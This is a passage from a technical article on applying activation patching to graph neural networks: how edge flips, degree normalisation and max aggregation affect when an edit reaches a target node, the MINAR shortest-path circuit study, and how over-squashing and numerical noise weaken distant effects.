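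For edge flips, the layer bound separates the two situations fairly well. When $\ell\ge L-q$, no update at an endpoint after the patch can influence the target. The states and edges are still mismatched, but the mismatch cannot affect the target's output, so claims about that output remain safe from it. When $\ell$ is smaller, the endpoints combine restored states with the wrong set of neighbours, and the result reaches the target. The 0.4 in the chain is easy to interpret because the network only adds. In a trained nonlinear network, a value of 0.4 could come partly from how the network processes an impossible input.

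### Degree normalisation

The rule of $q+1$ fails in the standard graph convolutional network. Its symmetric normalisation multiplies the message between nodes $i$ and $j$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}$$

where $d$ is a node's degree, the number of its edges, with one added for the self-loop. This weight depends on the degrees of both nodes. An edge flip changes the degree of each endpoint, so it also changes the weight of the endpoint's messages to all its other neighbours.

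Suppose the target has two neighbours, and one of them, u, has three. Counting self-loops, the degrees of the target and u are 3 and 4, so the weight on the link between them is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289. Deleting an edge between u and a node other than the target lowers u's degree to 3 and raises the weight to $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.333. The target then receives u's features with a larger weight, although those features are the same and the target has lost no edge. Here $q=1$ and the edit reaches the target at layer 1.

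Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, give a general formula that shows which networks behave this way. They write the matrix of message weights as

$$W=D^{-\beta}AD^{\beta-1}$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix with self-loops, $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The weight on a message from $j$ to $i$ is then $1/(d_i^{\beta}d_j^{1-\beta})$. With $\beta=1$, only the receiver's degree appears and the network takes a mean. With $\beta=1/2$, the normalisation is symmetric. For any $\beta$ below 1, the sender's degree matters, so a flip disturbs the endpoints' neighbours at once. Banihashem and colleagues repeat their update until the states settle, which means that there is no arrival layer in their model, but the weights follow the same formula. *Decoupled Graph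 Neural Networks for Large Dynamic Graphs* (2023) reaches the same conclusion: after an insertion, the stored equations fail at the endpoint and at its neighbours.

At layer $\ell$, a difference can therefore have spread $\ell$ hops from an endpoint instead of $\ell-1$. This shifts the other results by one layer as well:

| | Sum, mean or attention | Symmetric normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival layer | $q+1$ | $q$, or 1 if $q=0$ |
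| Most distant edge that can affect the target | $q=L-1$ | $q=L$ |
| First layer at which a full patch must recover the clean output | $L-q$ | $L-q+1$, or $L$ if $q=0$ |

In a graph convolutional network, the effect appears one layer earlier than the left-hand column gives, and a researcher may mistake this for a bug. An edit at $q=L$ would also fail as a control, so the control edit has to be at $q=L+1$.

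The early effect can be small. Deleting one of an endpoint's $k$ edges multiplies the weights on its messages to its remaining neighbours by $\sqrt{(k+1)/k}$, an increase of 15% for three edges and 0.5% for a hundred. For $q\ge 1$, any difference at the target at layer $q$ comes entirely from this reweighting, because adding or removing the message itself cannot affect the target until layer $q+1$. Comparing the differences at the two layers gives a first idea of how much the degree change matters.

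Degree can also enter through the features. Wu and colleagues used node degree as the input features in their experiments with the GIN architecture. If the software rebuilds such features after a flip, the endpoints differ at layer 0, and the edit arrives at layer $q$ even with plain summation. Position encodings, which describe where a node sits in the graph, can change at many nodes after one flip.

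### Keeping the degrees fixed

For language models, *Beyond Patching* (2026) requires the corrupted input to differ from the clean one only in the feature relevant to the task. Adding or deleting an edge in a graph convolutional network does not meet this requirement, because it changes both a connection and the degrees of its two endpoints.

One remedy is to swap two edges, replacing u–v and x–y with u–y and x–v. The four nodes must be different, and neither new edge can already be in the graph. Each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another, so every degree stays the same. The weights on all other edges are unchanged, and only the four endpoints can differ at layer 1. If $q$ is now the distance from the target to the nearest of the four, the arrival layer is again $q+1$. The earlier argument still applies because the shortest path to the nearest endpoint uses none of the swapped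 edges.

For example, let the target's only neighbour be u, and let u's only other neighbour be v. The link between the target and u has weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.408. Deleting u–v alone raises this weight to 0.5 and changes the target at layer 1. The swap replaces u–v with u–y, so the weight stays at 0.408 and the target cannot change before layer 2.

A swap, however, tests whether it matters which node u is connected to, while a deletion tests whether it matters that u has the connection at all. If v and y have the same degree and the same features, u will not change at layer 1, and any effect has to come from what lies beyond v and y. It also helps to place x, y and v further from the target than u, because a swap is harder to trace when several of its endpoints are at similar distances.

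Alternatively, the researcher can freeze the weights by computing the normalised matrix once from the clean graph and then setting only the deleted edge's two entries to zero. This removes the edge's messages without changing any other weight, so it restores $q+1$. Comparing the result with an ordinary deletion isolates the effect of the degree change. However, no actual graph would give that matrix, so the network would never receive this input in normal use either.

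Someone who can choose the architecture can avoid the problem by training a network that takes means. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, made this substitution in a model based on PageRank to make edge changes easier to analyse, and reported similar prediction performance. This evidence comes from one kind of model, and the substitution doesn't help explain a graph convolutional network that is already trained.

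### Maximum aggregation

With maximum aggregation, many edge flips have no effect. Adding or deleting a neighbour whose value is below the current maximum leaves the node unchanged. A deletion lowers the node to the next-highest value only if the deleted neighbour supplied the maximum. A node's state is usually a long list of numbers, and each entry has its own maximum, so a flip's effect stops at a node only if none of these maxima change. Wu and colleagues used 64 to 256 entries per state, and most of the nodes within reach of an edit still did not change.

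Adding or deleting an edge can have no effect at layer 1 and still change activations at later layers. Suppose nodes t, a, b and c start with values 0, 3, 1 and 5, and at each layer every node takes the maximum of its own value and its neighbours' values. The clean graph has the edges t–a and b–c, and the corrupted graph adds a–b.

| Layer | Clean (t, a, b, c) | Corrupted (t, a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
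| 0 | 0, 3, 1, 5 | 0, 3, 1, 5 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 5, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

At layer 1, the new edge carries the value 1 to a, which is below a's own value of 3, so every state in the graph is the same as it would be without the edge. By layer 2, b has received the value 5 from c, and the edge passes it to a. The target's state first differs at layer 3, one layer after the earliest possible arrival, $q+1=2$. Because a changed edge can have a delayed effect, Wu and colleagues' software checks every changed edge again at the start of each layer.

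After a feature swap, two runs that agree on every state in a layer will also agree in all later layers, unless the network reads the features again. After an edge flip, they may still differ in later layers, so a researcher should compare the runs at all layers before deciding that the edit has failed. Patching confirms that the difference here arises at layer 2. Restoring all of layer 1 leaves the output at 5 because the states are identical in both runs, while restoring all of layer 2 returns the output to 3.

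### How far a flip spreads

An edge flip generally changes fewer states than a feature swap because it starts one layer later. Suppose every node in a directed graph sends messages to $k$ others and no two routes meet. In a three-layer network, adding an edge changes the states of up to $1+k+k^2$ nodes, while changing a node's features changes up to $1+k+k^2+k^3$. For $k=7$ these are 57 and 400, and for $k=50$ they are about 2,600 and 128,000.

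The counts given earlier from Naman and colleagues, about 100 nodes per update on Arxiv (the sparser graph) and 17,500 on Products, both lie between the two estimates. That is plausible because their updates mix edge, node and feature changes. The comparison is loose, though, since real graphs have hubs and overlapping routes. The share of nodes affected also depends on the model. For an earlier version of the system, which used a different three-layer network, Naman and colleagues measured 0.1% of nodes on Arxiv and 4% on Products, against 0.06% and 0.7% for the later version. None of these percentages measures the spread of an edge flip alone.

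### Nodes that enter or leave the receptive field

Flipping an edge can also change which other nodes the target depends on. The nine-node path runs from node −2 to node 6, with the target at 0. In a four-layer network, nodes 5 and 6 are too far away to affect the target. Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 6 puts node 6 two hops from the target and node 5 three hops away. The corrupted run then differs from the clean one both in having a new connection and in letting the features of nodes 5 and 6 reach the target, so an effect at the target could come from either. Deleting an edge can instead remove nodes from the target's range, and on a path it cuts off every node beyond the edge.

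If a node is five hops from the target in one run and three in the other, it is also unclear where to plot it on a map of distance against layer.

Choosing the edge carefully avoids both difficulties. Adding an edge between two nodes whose distances from the target differ by at most one changes no node's distance, so the receptive field contains the same nodes as before. Deleting an edge changes no distances if its endpoints are equally far from the target, or if the farther endpoint has another neighbour that is as close to the target as the nearer endpoint. For example, if a six-membered ring in a molecule is attached to the rest of the structure at one atom, the ring atom farthest from the target has two equally short routes to it. Deleting one of that atom's two ring bonds changes no distances, but deleting the bond that attaches the ring would remove all six atoms from the receptive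 field.

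## A published circuit study that kept the edges fixed

Adding or deleting an edge complicates patching because the clean and corrupted runs no longer pass messages along the same routes. *MINAR*, by Jesse He and colleagues, avoids this by corrupting only the features of nodes and edges. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the first attempt to apply automated circuit discovery to graph neural networks. They wanted to find the neurons that carry out an algorithm on any graph, so they did not need to control where on the graph the corruption fell. Their shortest-path experiment is still a good setting for testing edits at a chosen distance, because the network learned a textbook algorithm that predicts every intermediate value.

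### The attribution score

The researchers treat the network as a computation graph whose vertices are single neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. A message-passing network applies the same neurons at every node of the input graph, so each neuron has one activation per node. If every activation had its own vertex, each input would have a different computation graph. The researchers wanted one circuit that holds across input graphs, so they used one vertex per neuron.

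Activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, and the shortest-path network has 18,240 of them. (*MINAR* describes patching as removing the connection instead of copying in a value from another run.) Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward run. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the score for one pair of graphs is

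$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\left(z_i'^{\,v}-z_i^{\,v}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are neuron $i$'s activations at node $v$ in the clean and corrupted runs. The loss $\mathcal{L}_v$ compares the two runs' outputs at $v$, and the last factor is its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with neuron $j$. The researchers average this score over many graphs and then take its absolute value. They also use a slower variant that averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the clean and corrupted ones.

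Averaging over nodes gives each connection one score but loses where its effect occurs. A connection that matters a lot at one node can get the same score as one that matters slightly everywhere. The absolute value comes after the averaging, so effects with opposite signs can also cancel. For example, +2 at one node and −2 at another average to 0.

In the shortest-path network, the scores give some information about timing because each neuron belongs to a single layer, but they do not show when a particular node first changed. The second experiment runs a two-layer network repeatedly, so each neuron acts at many steps and a single score cannot separate those steps.

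*MINAR* notes that another pooling operation could replace the mean. One could therefore compute the loss at a single target node and average the scores separately for each hop distance from it. This would show, at least roughly, where an effect is located, without extra runs.

### The shortest-path experiment

The network estimates every node's distance from a source node, where distance means the sum of the edge weights along the shortest route. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes these distances in repeated steps. At each step, a node adds each neighbour's current distance to the weight of the edge between them, and it takes the smallest sum as its new distance if that is smaller than its current one.

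A network that aggregates by taking the minimum can reproduce this step exactly. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that such a network must closely approximate the algorithm if a particular training loss is near enough to its lowest possible value. That loss combines the prediction error on a few small graphs with a penalty for every non-zero parameter.

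*MINAR* follows their training setup with two layers, which correspond to two steps of the algorithm. The source starts at 0 and every other node at 1000, a placeholder for "no distance yet". Each node has a self-loop of weight 0 so that it can keep its own value. The training graphs have at most six nodes, and the 300 test graphs have up to 200 nodes.

To corrupt a graph, the researchers set every edge weight to 0 and swapped the starting features, so that the source had 1000 and all other nodes had 0. They then took the highest-scoring connections and extended each into a full path from the network's input to its output. The resulting circuit contains 10 of the 18,240 connections.

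Ten non-zero parameters is also the theoretical minimum. Nerem and colleagues show that a network of $L$ message-passing layers, each built from two small networks that are $m$ layers deep, needs at least $mL+mK+K$ non-zero parameters to carry out $K$ steps of the algorithm. With $m$, $L$ and $K$ all equal to 2, the minimum is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

On the test graphs, the circuit alone had a loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the loss to about 21,870. The loss is the sum of the relative errors of all nodes within two steps of the source, averaged over the graphs. These figures are strong evidence that the circuit's ten connections account for the network's accuracy.

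The results are much weaker evidence for the choice of corruption. Ranking connections by their trained weights found the same circuit without any corrupted graph. Training had penalised non-zero weights, and the circuit the researchers could extract shrank from 73 connections after 1,000 passes through the training data to 10 by the 3,000th. In the second experiment, where a single, less sparse network performs seven tasks, the scores that use corrupted inputs did better than the weights on most tasks.

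### Why the edges stayed fixed

Keeping the same nodes and edges lets the researchers match every activation in the clean run with one in the corrupted run. They compare this to changing a name in a sentence while keeping the sentence's structure. They add that one could also change the graph's structure, particularly for two of the seven tasks, finding bridges (edges whose removal would disconnect the graph) and finding articulation points (nodes whose removal would do so).

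Both answers depend only on which edges exist, but the corruption for these tasks removed only the node positions, which are numbers that order the nodes. The correct answers are therefore the same for the clean and corrupted graphs. A neuron that responds only to the graph's structure has the same activation in both runs, so its outgoing connections score exactly zero however much they matter. The path-building step may still add them to the circuit despite their zero score.

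Deleting an edge would test these neurons directly. A ring of six nodes has no bridges, but deleting one edge turns the other five into bridges. Both ends of the edge opposite the deleted one are two hops from the nearest end of the deleted edge, so by the rule for edge flips, their states can first change at layer 3. In the seven-task network, layer 3 is in the second pass through its two layers. If the answer for that opposite edge changed after only one pass, that would point to a bug in the code.

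### Changing one edge weight

In the shortest-path task, a local edit can change a single edge weight. This avoids the main difficulties of edge flips because the routes and node degrees stay the same. Like a flip, the edit acts at every layer and cannot reach the target before layer $q+1$, where $q$ is the hop distance from the target to the edge's nearer endpoint.

The example is a path s–u–t with source s, target t and edge weights of 3 and 4. The table lists the values that the ideal two-layer algorithm computes for s, u and t, in that order, after either weight is raised by 2 and after the whole-graph corruption from *MINAR*.

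| Layer | Clean | First weight 3 → 5 | Second weight 4 → 6 | Whole-graph corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1000, 1000 | 0, 1000, 1000 | 0, 1000, 1000 | 1000, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 3, 1000 | 0, 5, 1000 | 0, 3, 1000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 7 | 0, 5, 9 | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first edge has $q=1$, and changing its weight changes t at layer 2, the earliest layer the rule allows. The second edge touches t, so $q=0$ and the change could reach t at layer 1. But u still has its placeholder value at that layer, so the candidate value for t through u is 1004 or 1006, and t stays at 1000 in both runs. The second weight first affects t at layer 2, once u has a real distance.

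Both edits raise the output from 7 to 9, but patching distinguishes them. Restoring u at layer 1 undoes the first edit completely, so the effect is 1. For the second edit, the same patch replaces 3 with 3, so the effect is 0. Restoring the edited weight in one layer at a time also separates the two edits, because the first weight matters only in layer 1 and the second only in layer 2.

After $k$ steps, the algorithm has considered only routes of at most $k$ edges from the source. A changed weight therefore cannot affect t until $k$ reaches the smallest number of edges on any route from s to t that crosses the edited edge. On the path, that number is 2 for both edges.

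In a correct network, a difference can still appear at t earlier than this, at layer $q+1$ or later. If it does, t's state holds something besides the algorithm's current distance.

*MINAR* contains an example of such a state. In an earlier version of the experiment, the graphs had no self-loops, so the minimum covered only a node's neighbours. The network learned to store the neighbours' best offer in one neuron and the amount by which that offer exceeded the node's own value in another. In the next layer, it subtracted the second from the first. In an idealised form of this circuit, t holds 1004 and 4 at layer 1 of the clean run. Raising the second weight to 6 changes these to 1006 and 6, but the distance they represent is still 1000. An early difference therefore doesn't prove that the network uses a different algorithm.

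### When a shorter route hides the edit

Adding a node x, joined to s by an edge of weight 2 and to t by an edge of weight 4, creates a route of length 6. This is shorter than the original 7, so t ends at 6. Raising either original weight only lengthens the longer route, so t stays at 6. If the first weight rises, u changes at layer 1 and the effect stops there. If the second weight rises, no node's state changes at any layer.

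The arrival layer is therefore only a lower bound. Lowering a weight can reveal the hidden route. For example, if the first weight falls from 3 to 1, the route through u has length 5 and t drops from 6 to 5.

Attribution patching can miss even this visible effect. At the clean input, t takes its value from x, so a small change at u has no effect and the gradient is 0. Multiplying this gradient by the change at u, which is −2, gives 0, but patching u changes t by −1. The slower variant does better because it also takes gradients between the two inputs. The gradient is 0 over the first half of the interval and 1 over the second half, where the route through u is shorter, so it averages about one half and gives the correct −1. For local edits in networks that take a minimum or maximum, patching directly is safer, and a single pair of graphs usually has few enough sites to make this practical.

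### Local edits and whole-graph corruption

Under the whole-graph corruption, t already differs from its clean value at layer 0. The hop-distance rule then predicts no zeros, so the researcher cannot use it to check the patching code. The final difference of 7 at t also comes from both the changed source and the changed weights, and patching cannot divide it between the two edges.

But whole-graph corruption is well suited to searching for neurons. It disturbs every route at once, so the search is unlikely to miss a neuron that carries distances. A single local edit might fall on a route that isn't the shortest and give every neuron a score of zero. A researcher could use whole-graph corruption to find the circuit and local edits to check when and where it acts.

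Each node's state between the two layers has eight entries, and the minimal circuit uses one of them. After the first weight changes, restoring all of u's state at layer 1 will necessarily recover the clean output, so the informative test is to restore only the entry the circuit uses. An effect near 1 would support the circuit as an explanation of what passes from u to t, and a much smaller effect would count against it.

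Local edits could also test a shortcut that the researchers found in another network, trained to predict both distance and whether a node is reachable from the source. This network computes its reachability score by multiplying an internal distance by −0.2927 and adding 2.6463, so the score turns negative once that distance exceeds about 9.04. If the network relies only on this shortcut, a large enough weight increase on t's only route should make it classify t as unreachable, even though raising an edge's weight never makes a node unreachable. On the path s–u–t, raising either weight should have this effect, since only their sum matters. The full network classified every node in the test set correctly, so accuracy alone did not reveal the shortcut.

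### Other interventions on graph models

Other recent studies that intervene in graph models do not appear to place edits by distance either. The closest is *LLM Enhancers for GNNs* (2025). It uses interchange interventions, a form of patching that swaps one variable's value between two inputs and compares the result with a simple causal model. In its worked example, a node's class is the most common class among its neighbours, and the swapped variable is one neighbour's class. That neighbour is always one hop away, so the example cannot show how an effect depends on distance.

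*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026) applies activation patching to a transformer that reads a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens and predicts shortest-path distances. The paper reports signs of a process spread over several layers, in which early attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) represent which nodes are adjacent and a single later head does something like a breadth-first search. Because the model is a transformer, an edit's hop distance from the target node doesn't determine the earliest layer at which the edit can have an effect.

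*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) intervenes on the node states of a message-passing network that simulates fluid flow. It changes the states after the last message-passing layer, so no remaining layer can carry a change from one node to another. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) combines attention weights across layers to trace how information flows between input nodes. When every node could attend to every other, the flow patterns tended not to correlate with the input graph, so hop distance may be a poor guide to where an edit's effect will go in such a model.

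## Distant edits that arrive too weak to measure

In the shortest-path network from *MINAR*, raising an edge weight by 2 raised the target's output by 2, because a minimum passes a value on unchanged. In networks that average or normalise their messages, each node mixes the edit's signal with messages from its other neighbours, so the signal usually shrinks at every hop. An edit well inside the receptive field can then change the target by too little to measure. This weakening is called over-squashing, because a node has to compress more and more messages into a state of fixed size.

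### How averaging dilutes an edit

Suppose each layer replaces a node's value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. If one node starts 1 higher in the corrupted graph, the target's final value differs by that node's weight in the target's output. When the number of layers equals the hop distance and only one shortest path connects the two nodes, the weight is a product with one factor per hop. Each factor is 1 divided by the number of values the receiving node averages.

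- On a long path, every node averages three values. An edit five hops away has a weight of 1/243 after five layers, or 0.0041.
- In a binary tree, let the edit be at a leaf and the target at the root, five hops up. The four nodes between them each average four values (their own, their parent's and their two children's) and the root averages three. The weight is 1/768, or 0.0013.
- Suppose the edited node and the target are both attached to a hub with 100 neighbours, and the target has no other neighbour. The hub averages 101 values and the target averages two, so the weight is 1/202, or 0.0050.

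The edit in the hub example is only two hops away, yet it is about as weak as an edit five hops away on the path. An edit two hops away on the path would have a weight of 1/9, which is 22 times the weight in the hub example. The weight also depends on the direction in which the edit travels. An edit at the root of the tree reaches a leaf with weight 1/512, because a leaf averages only two values.

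### The bound on the derivative

Trained networks also multiply by learned weights and apply nonlinear functions, so their sensitivity has no such simple formula. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, proved an upper limit instead. For an edited node $e$, a target $t$ and $L$ layers, it is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial h_e^{(0)}}\right\|\le (c_\sigma\,w\,p)^L\,(S^L)_{te},\qquad S=c_rI+c_aA$$

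The left side measures how fast the target's final state changes as the edited node's features change. On the right, $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function (1 for ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero), $w$ is the largest entry in any weight matrix, and $p$ is the width, the number of values in a node's state. In the matrix $S$, $c_r$ weights a node's own previous state, $c_a$ weights its neighbours' messages, and $A$ holds the normalised connections. The entry $(S^L)_{te}$ adds up the weights of all $L$-step routes from $e$ to $t$, where a step may stay in place.

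The first factor depends only on the model and the second only on the graph. In the averaging examples, the first factor is 1 and the second is the weight. If $e$ is more than $L$ hops away, no $L$-step route exists, so the second factor is zero, which is the hop-distance rule.

The bound holds at every input, so it covers a full feature swap as well as a tiny change. A small bound guarantees a weak effect, but an effect can also be weak when the bound is large, because the learned weights may cancel or block the signal. For networks of ordinary size, the bound is usually large. With a width of 64 and a largest weight of 0.5, the model factor for five layers is $32^5$, or about 34 million, and dividing that by 243 still leaves a bound far above any realistic effect. The second factor is therefore more useful for comparing edits within one model than for predicting the size of any single effect.

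Di Giovanni and colleagues give a second bound for networks whose depth is close to the distance. It applies to symmetric normalisation with $c_a$ at most 1. If $L=r+k$, so that $k$ is the slack and is smaller than $r$, then

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_t^{(r+k)}}{\partial h_e^{(0)}}\right\|\le C_k\,\gamma_{r+k}(t,e)\left(\frac{2c_\sigma wp}{d_{\min}}\right)^r$$

Here $\gamma_{r+k}(t,e)$ is the number of walks of at most $r+k$ steps between the two nodes, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the graph, and $C_k$ depends on the slack but not on $r$ or the graph. The bound shrinks exponentially with distance when few walks connect the nodes and $2c_\sigma wp$ is smaller than $d_{\min}$. The second condition is demanding, since the network of width 64 would need every node to have more than 64 neighbours. Di Giovanni and colleagues reply that larger weights raise sensitivity everywhere in the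 graph, so nearby nodes should still, on average, have exponentially more influence than distant ones.

Distance alone does not determine the size of the effect. For three families of graphs, they calculated the graph factor exactly for a graph convolutional network with as many layers as hops. Their formulas give these values:

| Graph | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with extra crossing edges | 0.198 | 0.026 |
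| Plain ring, with the two nodes on opposite sides | 0.063 | 0.0020 |
| Clique (a fully connected group) joined to a path | 0.014 | 0.00014 |

At ten hops, the strongest and weakest cases differ by a factor of nearly 190. Di Giovanni and colleagues trained four architectures to copy a label between two nodes in these graphs. The task was consistently hardest on the clique with a path and easiest on the ring with crossing edges, as the formulas suggest. Wider states let the graph convolutional network carry the label further. The bounds assume that a network weights all edges alike apart from degree normalisation. Attention could reduce the dilution by giving little weight to irrelevant neighbours, or make it worse by giving little weight to useful ones. The attention network in these tests also failed once the distance was large enough.

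### Slack strengthens the signal and spreads it out

Extra layers give the signal more routes to the target. The table shows the averaging network on a long path, with the edit five hops from the target. The last column applies the earlier count of sites that can carry the effect.

| Layers | Weight of the edit | Candidate sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0041 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0082 | 12 |
| 7 | 0.0128 | 20 |
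| 8 | 0.0171 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.0246 | 48 |

Going from five layers to ten makes the signal six times stronger but also gives it eight times as many possible locations. An edit with no slack is therefore the hardest to detect, although it is the easiest to localise.

The gain also has a limit. On this path the weight peaks just below 0.05, at a little under 40 layers, and then falls as the signal spreads out. In trained networks, adding layers can stop helping sooner. Di Giovanni and colleagues proved that, if the weights are small enough, the gradients used in training shrink exponentially as layers are added, so a deep network may never learn to use the distant input. They conjecture that, for a given graph and limits on the model's width and weights, no number of layers would be enough beyond a certain distance.

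A researcher cannot add layers to a trained network without changing the model, but can move the edit closer to the target node. In the five-layer network on the path, moving the edit from five hops to four raises its weight from 1/243 to 5/243, because the signal can now stay in place at any one of the five layers. The number of candidate sites rises only from 6 to 10. At three hops, the weight is 15/243 and there are 14 sites. In the binary tree, moving the edit from the leaf to its parent raises the weight from 1/768 to 1/144.

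Moving the edit one hop closer to the target therefore has little downside. If an edit at distance $L$ has no measurable effect, the obvious next distance to try is $L-1$, or $L-2$ in a network that drops each node's own state.

### What a weak signal does to patching results

A weak signal can make an edit appear to arrive late. In a ten-layer averaging network on the path, the difference at the target is 0 up to layer 4, 0.0041 at layer 5, 0.0082 at layer 6 and 0.0128 at layer 7. A researcher who disregards differences below 0.01 will conclude that the edit arrives at layer 7 instead of layer 5, and one who uses a cutoff of 0.03 will conclude that it never arrives. Dilution cannot make an edit appear to arrive early, because it cannot turn an exact zero into a difference.

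Weak signals also make the normalised effect unreliable because they leave only a small gap between the clean and corrupted outputs. Suppose a patch at an irrelevant site should have no effect, but a numerical error shifts the patched output by 0.001. The table shows how large that error becomes after normalisation in five-layer averaging networks.

| Edit | Gap between outputs | Apparent effect |
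|---|---|---|
| Path, one hop from the target | 0.185 | 0.005 |
| Path, five hops from the target | 0.0041 | 0.24 |
| Binary tree, leaf to root | 0.0013 | 0.77 |

An error that is negligible in the first case looks like a major finding in the last. The pairs with the smallest gaps can therefore dominate an average of normalised effects over many graphs, even though they carry the least information.

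Strange scores can have causes other than a small gap. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports two attention heads whose clean activations moved the output away from the clean prediction, by 25.5% and 18.5% of the gap. The paper attributes this to the clean activations disrupting the rest of the corrupted computation. A reader needs the raw gap as well as the ratio to tell such interference from numerical error.

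An error of 0.001 would be very large in the 32-bit numbers that many graph networks use, where neighbouring values near 1 are about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart. At that precision, an edit's weight falls below the spacing only when the edit is at least 15 hops away on the path, or 12 in the binary tree. The 16-bit format bfloat16 is much coarser, with a spacing of 0.0078 just above 1, so a root state that should change from 1 to 1.0013 stays at 1. The researcher then measures an effect of exactly zero, even though the edit is within reach.

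The choice of metric can also hide an effect. Zhang and Nanda describe a language model in which certain attention heads lower the probability of the correct name. That probability averaged 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Their threshold for detection was a drop of about 0.027, and they missed one of the two heads known to have this role.

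Classifiers on graphs have the same problem when they are confident. If the logits of two classes differ by 4, raising the difference by 0.05 changes the probability by less than 0.001, whereas the same shift from an even split changes it by more than 0.012. The predicted class would not change in either case. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. The logit difference is one such metric and the safer default for distant edits.

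A null result at a distant site may therefore occur because the signal became too weak, the metric hid it, another route masked it, or the network learned to ignore the input.

### Measuring a weak effect

It helps to first record the raw difference at every layer, at the target and along the route to it. On the path with five layers, the leading edge of the signal is 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, 1/81 and 1/243. A steady decline like this suggests dilution. If the difference instead drops to exactly zero at one node, that node blocked the signal, perhaps because a maximum or a ReLU removed it. In the hub example, the difference is 1/101 at the hub and 1/202 at the target, so nearly all of the loss happens at the hub.

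Comparing edits at the same distance but with different connections to the target can also help. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (Miquel-Oliver, Gil-Sorribes and colleagues, 2026) measures the connection between two nodes by their effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between them if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. It depends on all routes between the nodes and falls when there are more of them. The paper also divides it by hop distance to find pairs that are poorly connected for how close they are. Opposite corners of a four-node square have a resistance per hop of 0.5, while the ends of a two-edge path have 1. The averaging network gives the same ranking, since the weight after two layers is 2/9 between opposite corners of the square and 1/9 between nodes two edges apart on a long path.

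But resistance does not account for competing messages. It is 5 both from leaf to root in the binary tree and over five hops along the path, although the weight is 1/768 in the tree and 1/243 on the path. The resistance between two neighbours of a hub is 2 however many other neighbours the hub has. Counting routes does not account for competing messages either. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that counts the walks of a given length between two nodes. With five layers, that count is 1 for both the path and the tree.

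It is better to compute the graph factor directly, by putting 1 at the edited node and 0 everywhere else, then applying the network's own averaging or normalisation step $L$ times without the learned weights. The resulting value at the target is the factor, which reflects the number of routes from the edited node and how much other neighbours dilute the signal along them. If measured effects at one distance rise and fall with this factor, dilution is a reasonable explanation. If two edits have the same factor and similar feature changes but very different effects, the learned weights must account for much of the difference.

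Learned weights can matter more than the graph in some designs. Ribeiro, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring*, study networks that learn a linear transformation for each node and apply it to messages. They define a version of effective resistance that includes these transformations. For two nodes joined by one edge, changing the transformations alone can move this resistance anywhere between 0 and 2, a variation that a factor computed only from the graph would not capture.

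The last requirement is a threshold based on the rounding noise that GPU routines can introduce between runs. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that graph networks are especially prone to this noise because they rely heavily on parallel sums.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that, in sums of a million numbers, the variation followed a normal distribution for one method of adding but not for another, and its size depended on the type of GPU. A cutoff of three standard deviations is therefore hard to justify in general. Running the clean graph perhaps 20 times on the same machine and recording the largest difference at each site is simple and assumes less. An edit's effect should be several times larger than that difference before anyone interprets it.

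Each site should have its own threshold, because the largest variation grew with the number of values added, and hubs add the most values. Absolute differences are safer than relative ones here, because a relative difference divides by the entry, and ReLU networks produce many entries that are exactly zero.

An edge flip can cause rounding differences even in a deterministic program, because it changes the edge list and may alter the order of additions at nodes the edit has not reached. Shuffling the clean graph's edge list and rerunning the program shows how large these differences are.

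### The dispute over what over-squashing is

The advice above assumes that over-squashing is a loss of signal strength, which is how much of the literature defines it. Attali and colleagues, for example, describe it as a regime in which the derivative decays rapidly with distance. Others argue that the term covers several problems, and the differences between them affect how to interpret a weak patching result.

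*Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the term "oversquashing" and distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck. A topological bottleneck is a property of the graph, such as two large communities joined by a single edge. A computational bottleneck is the number of messages that feed into a node's state, counting a node once for each route its messages take. In one illustration, this count is 24 after three layers, although the receptive field contains only 9 nodes.

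Either bottleneck can occur without the other. A grid has no narrow connection, but the number of routes grows quickly with depth, and the derivative between opposite corners still declines. A hub creates a computational bottleneck after a single layer. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica conclude that low sensitivity does not prove that either bottleneck is present.

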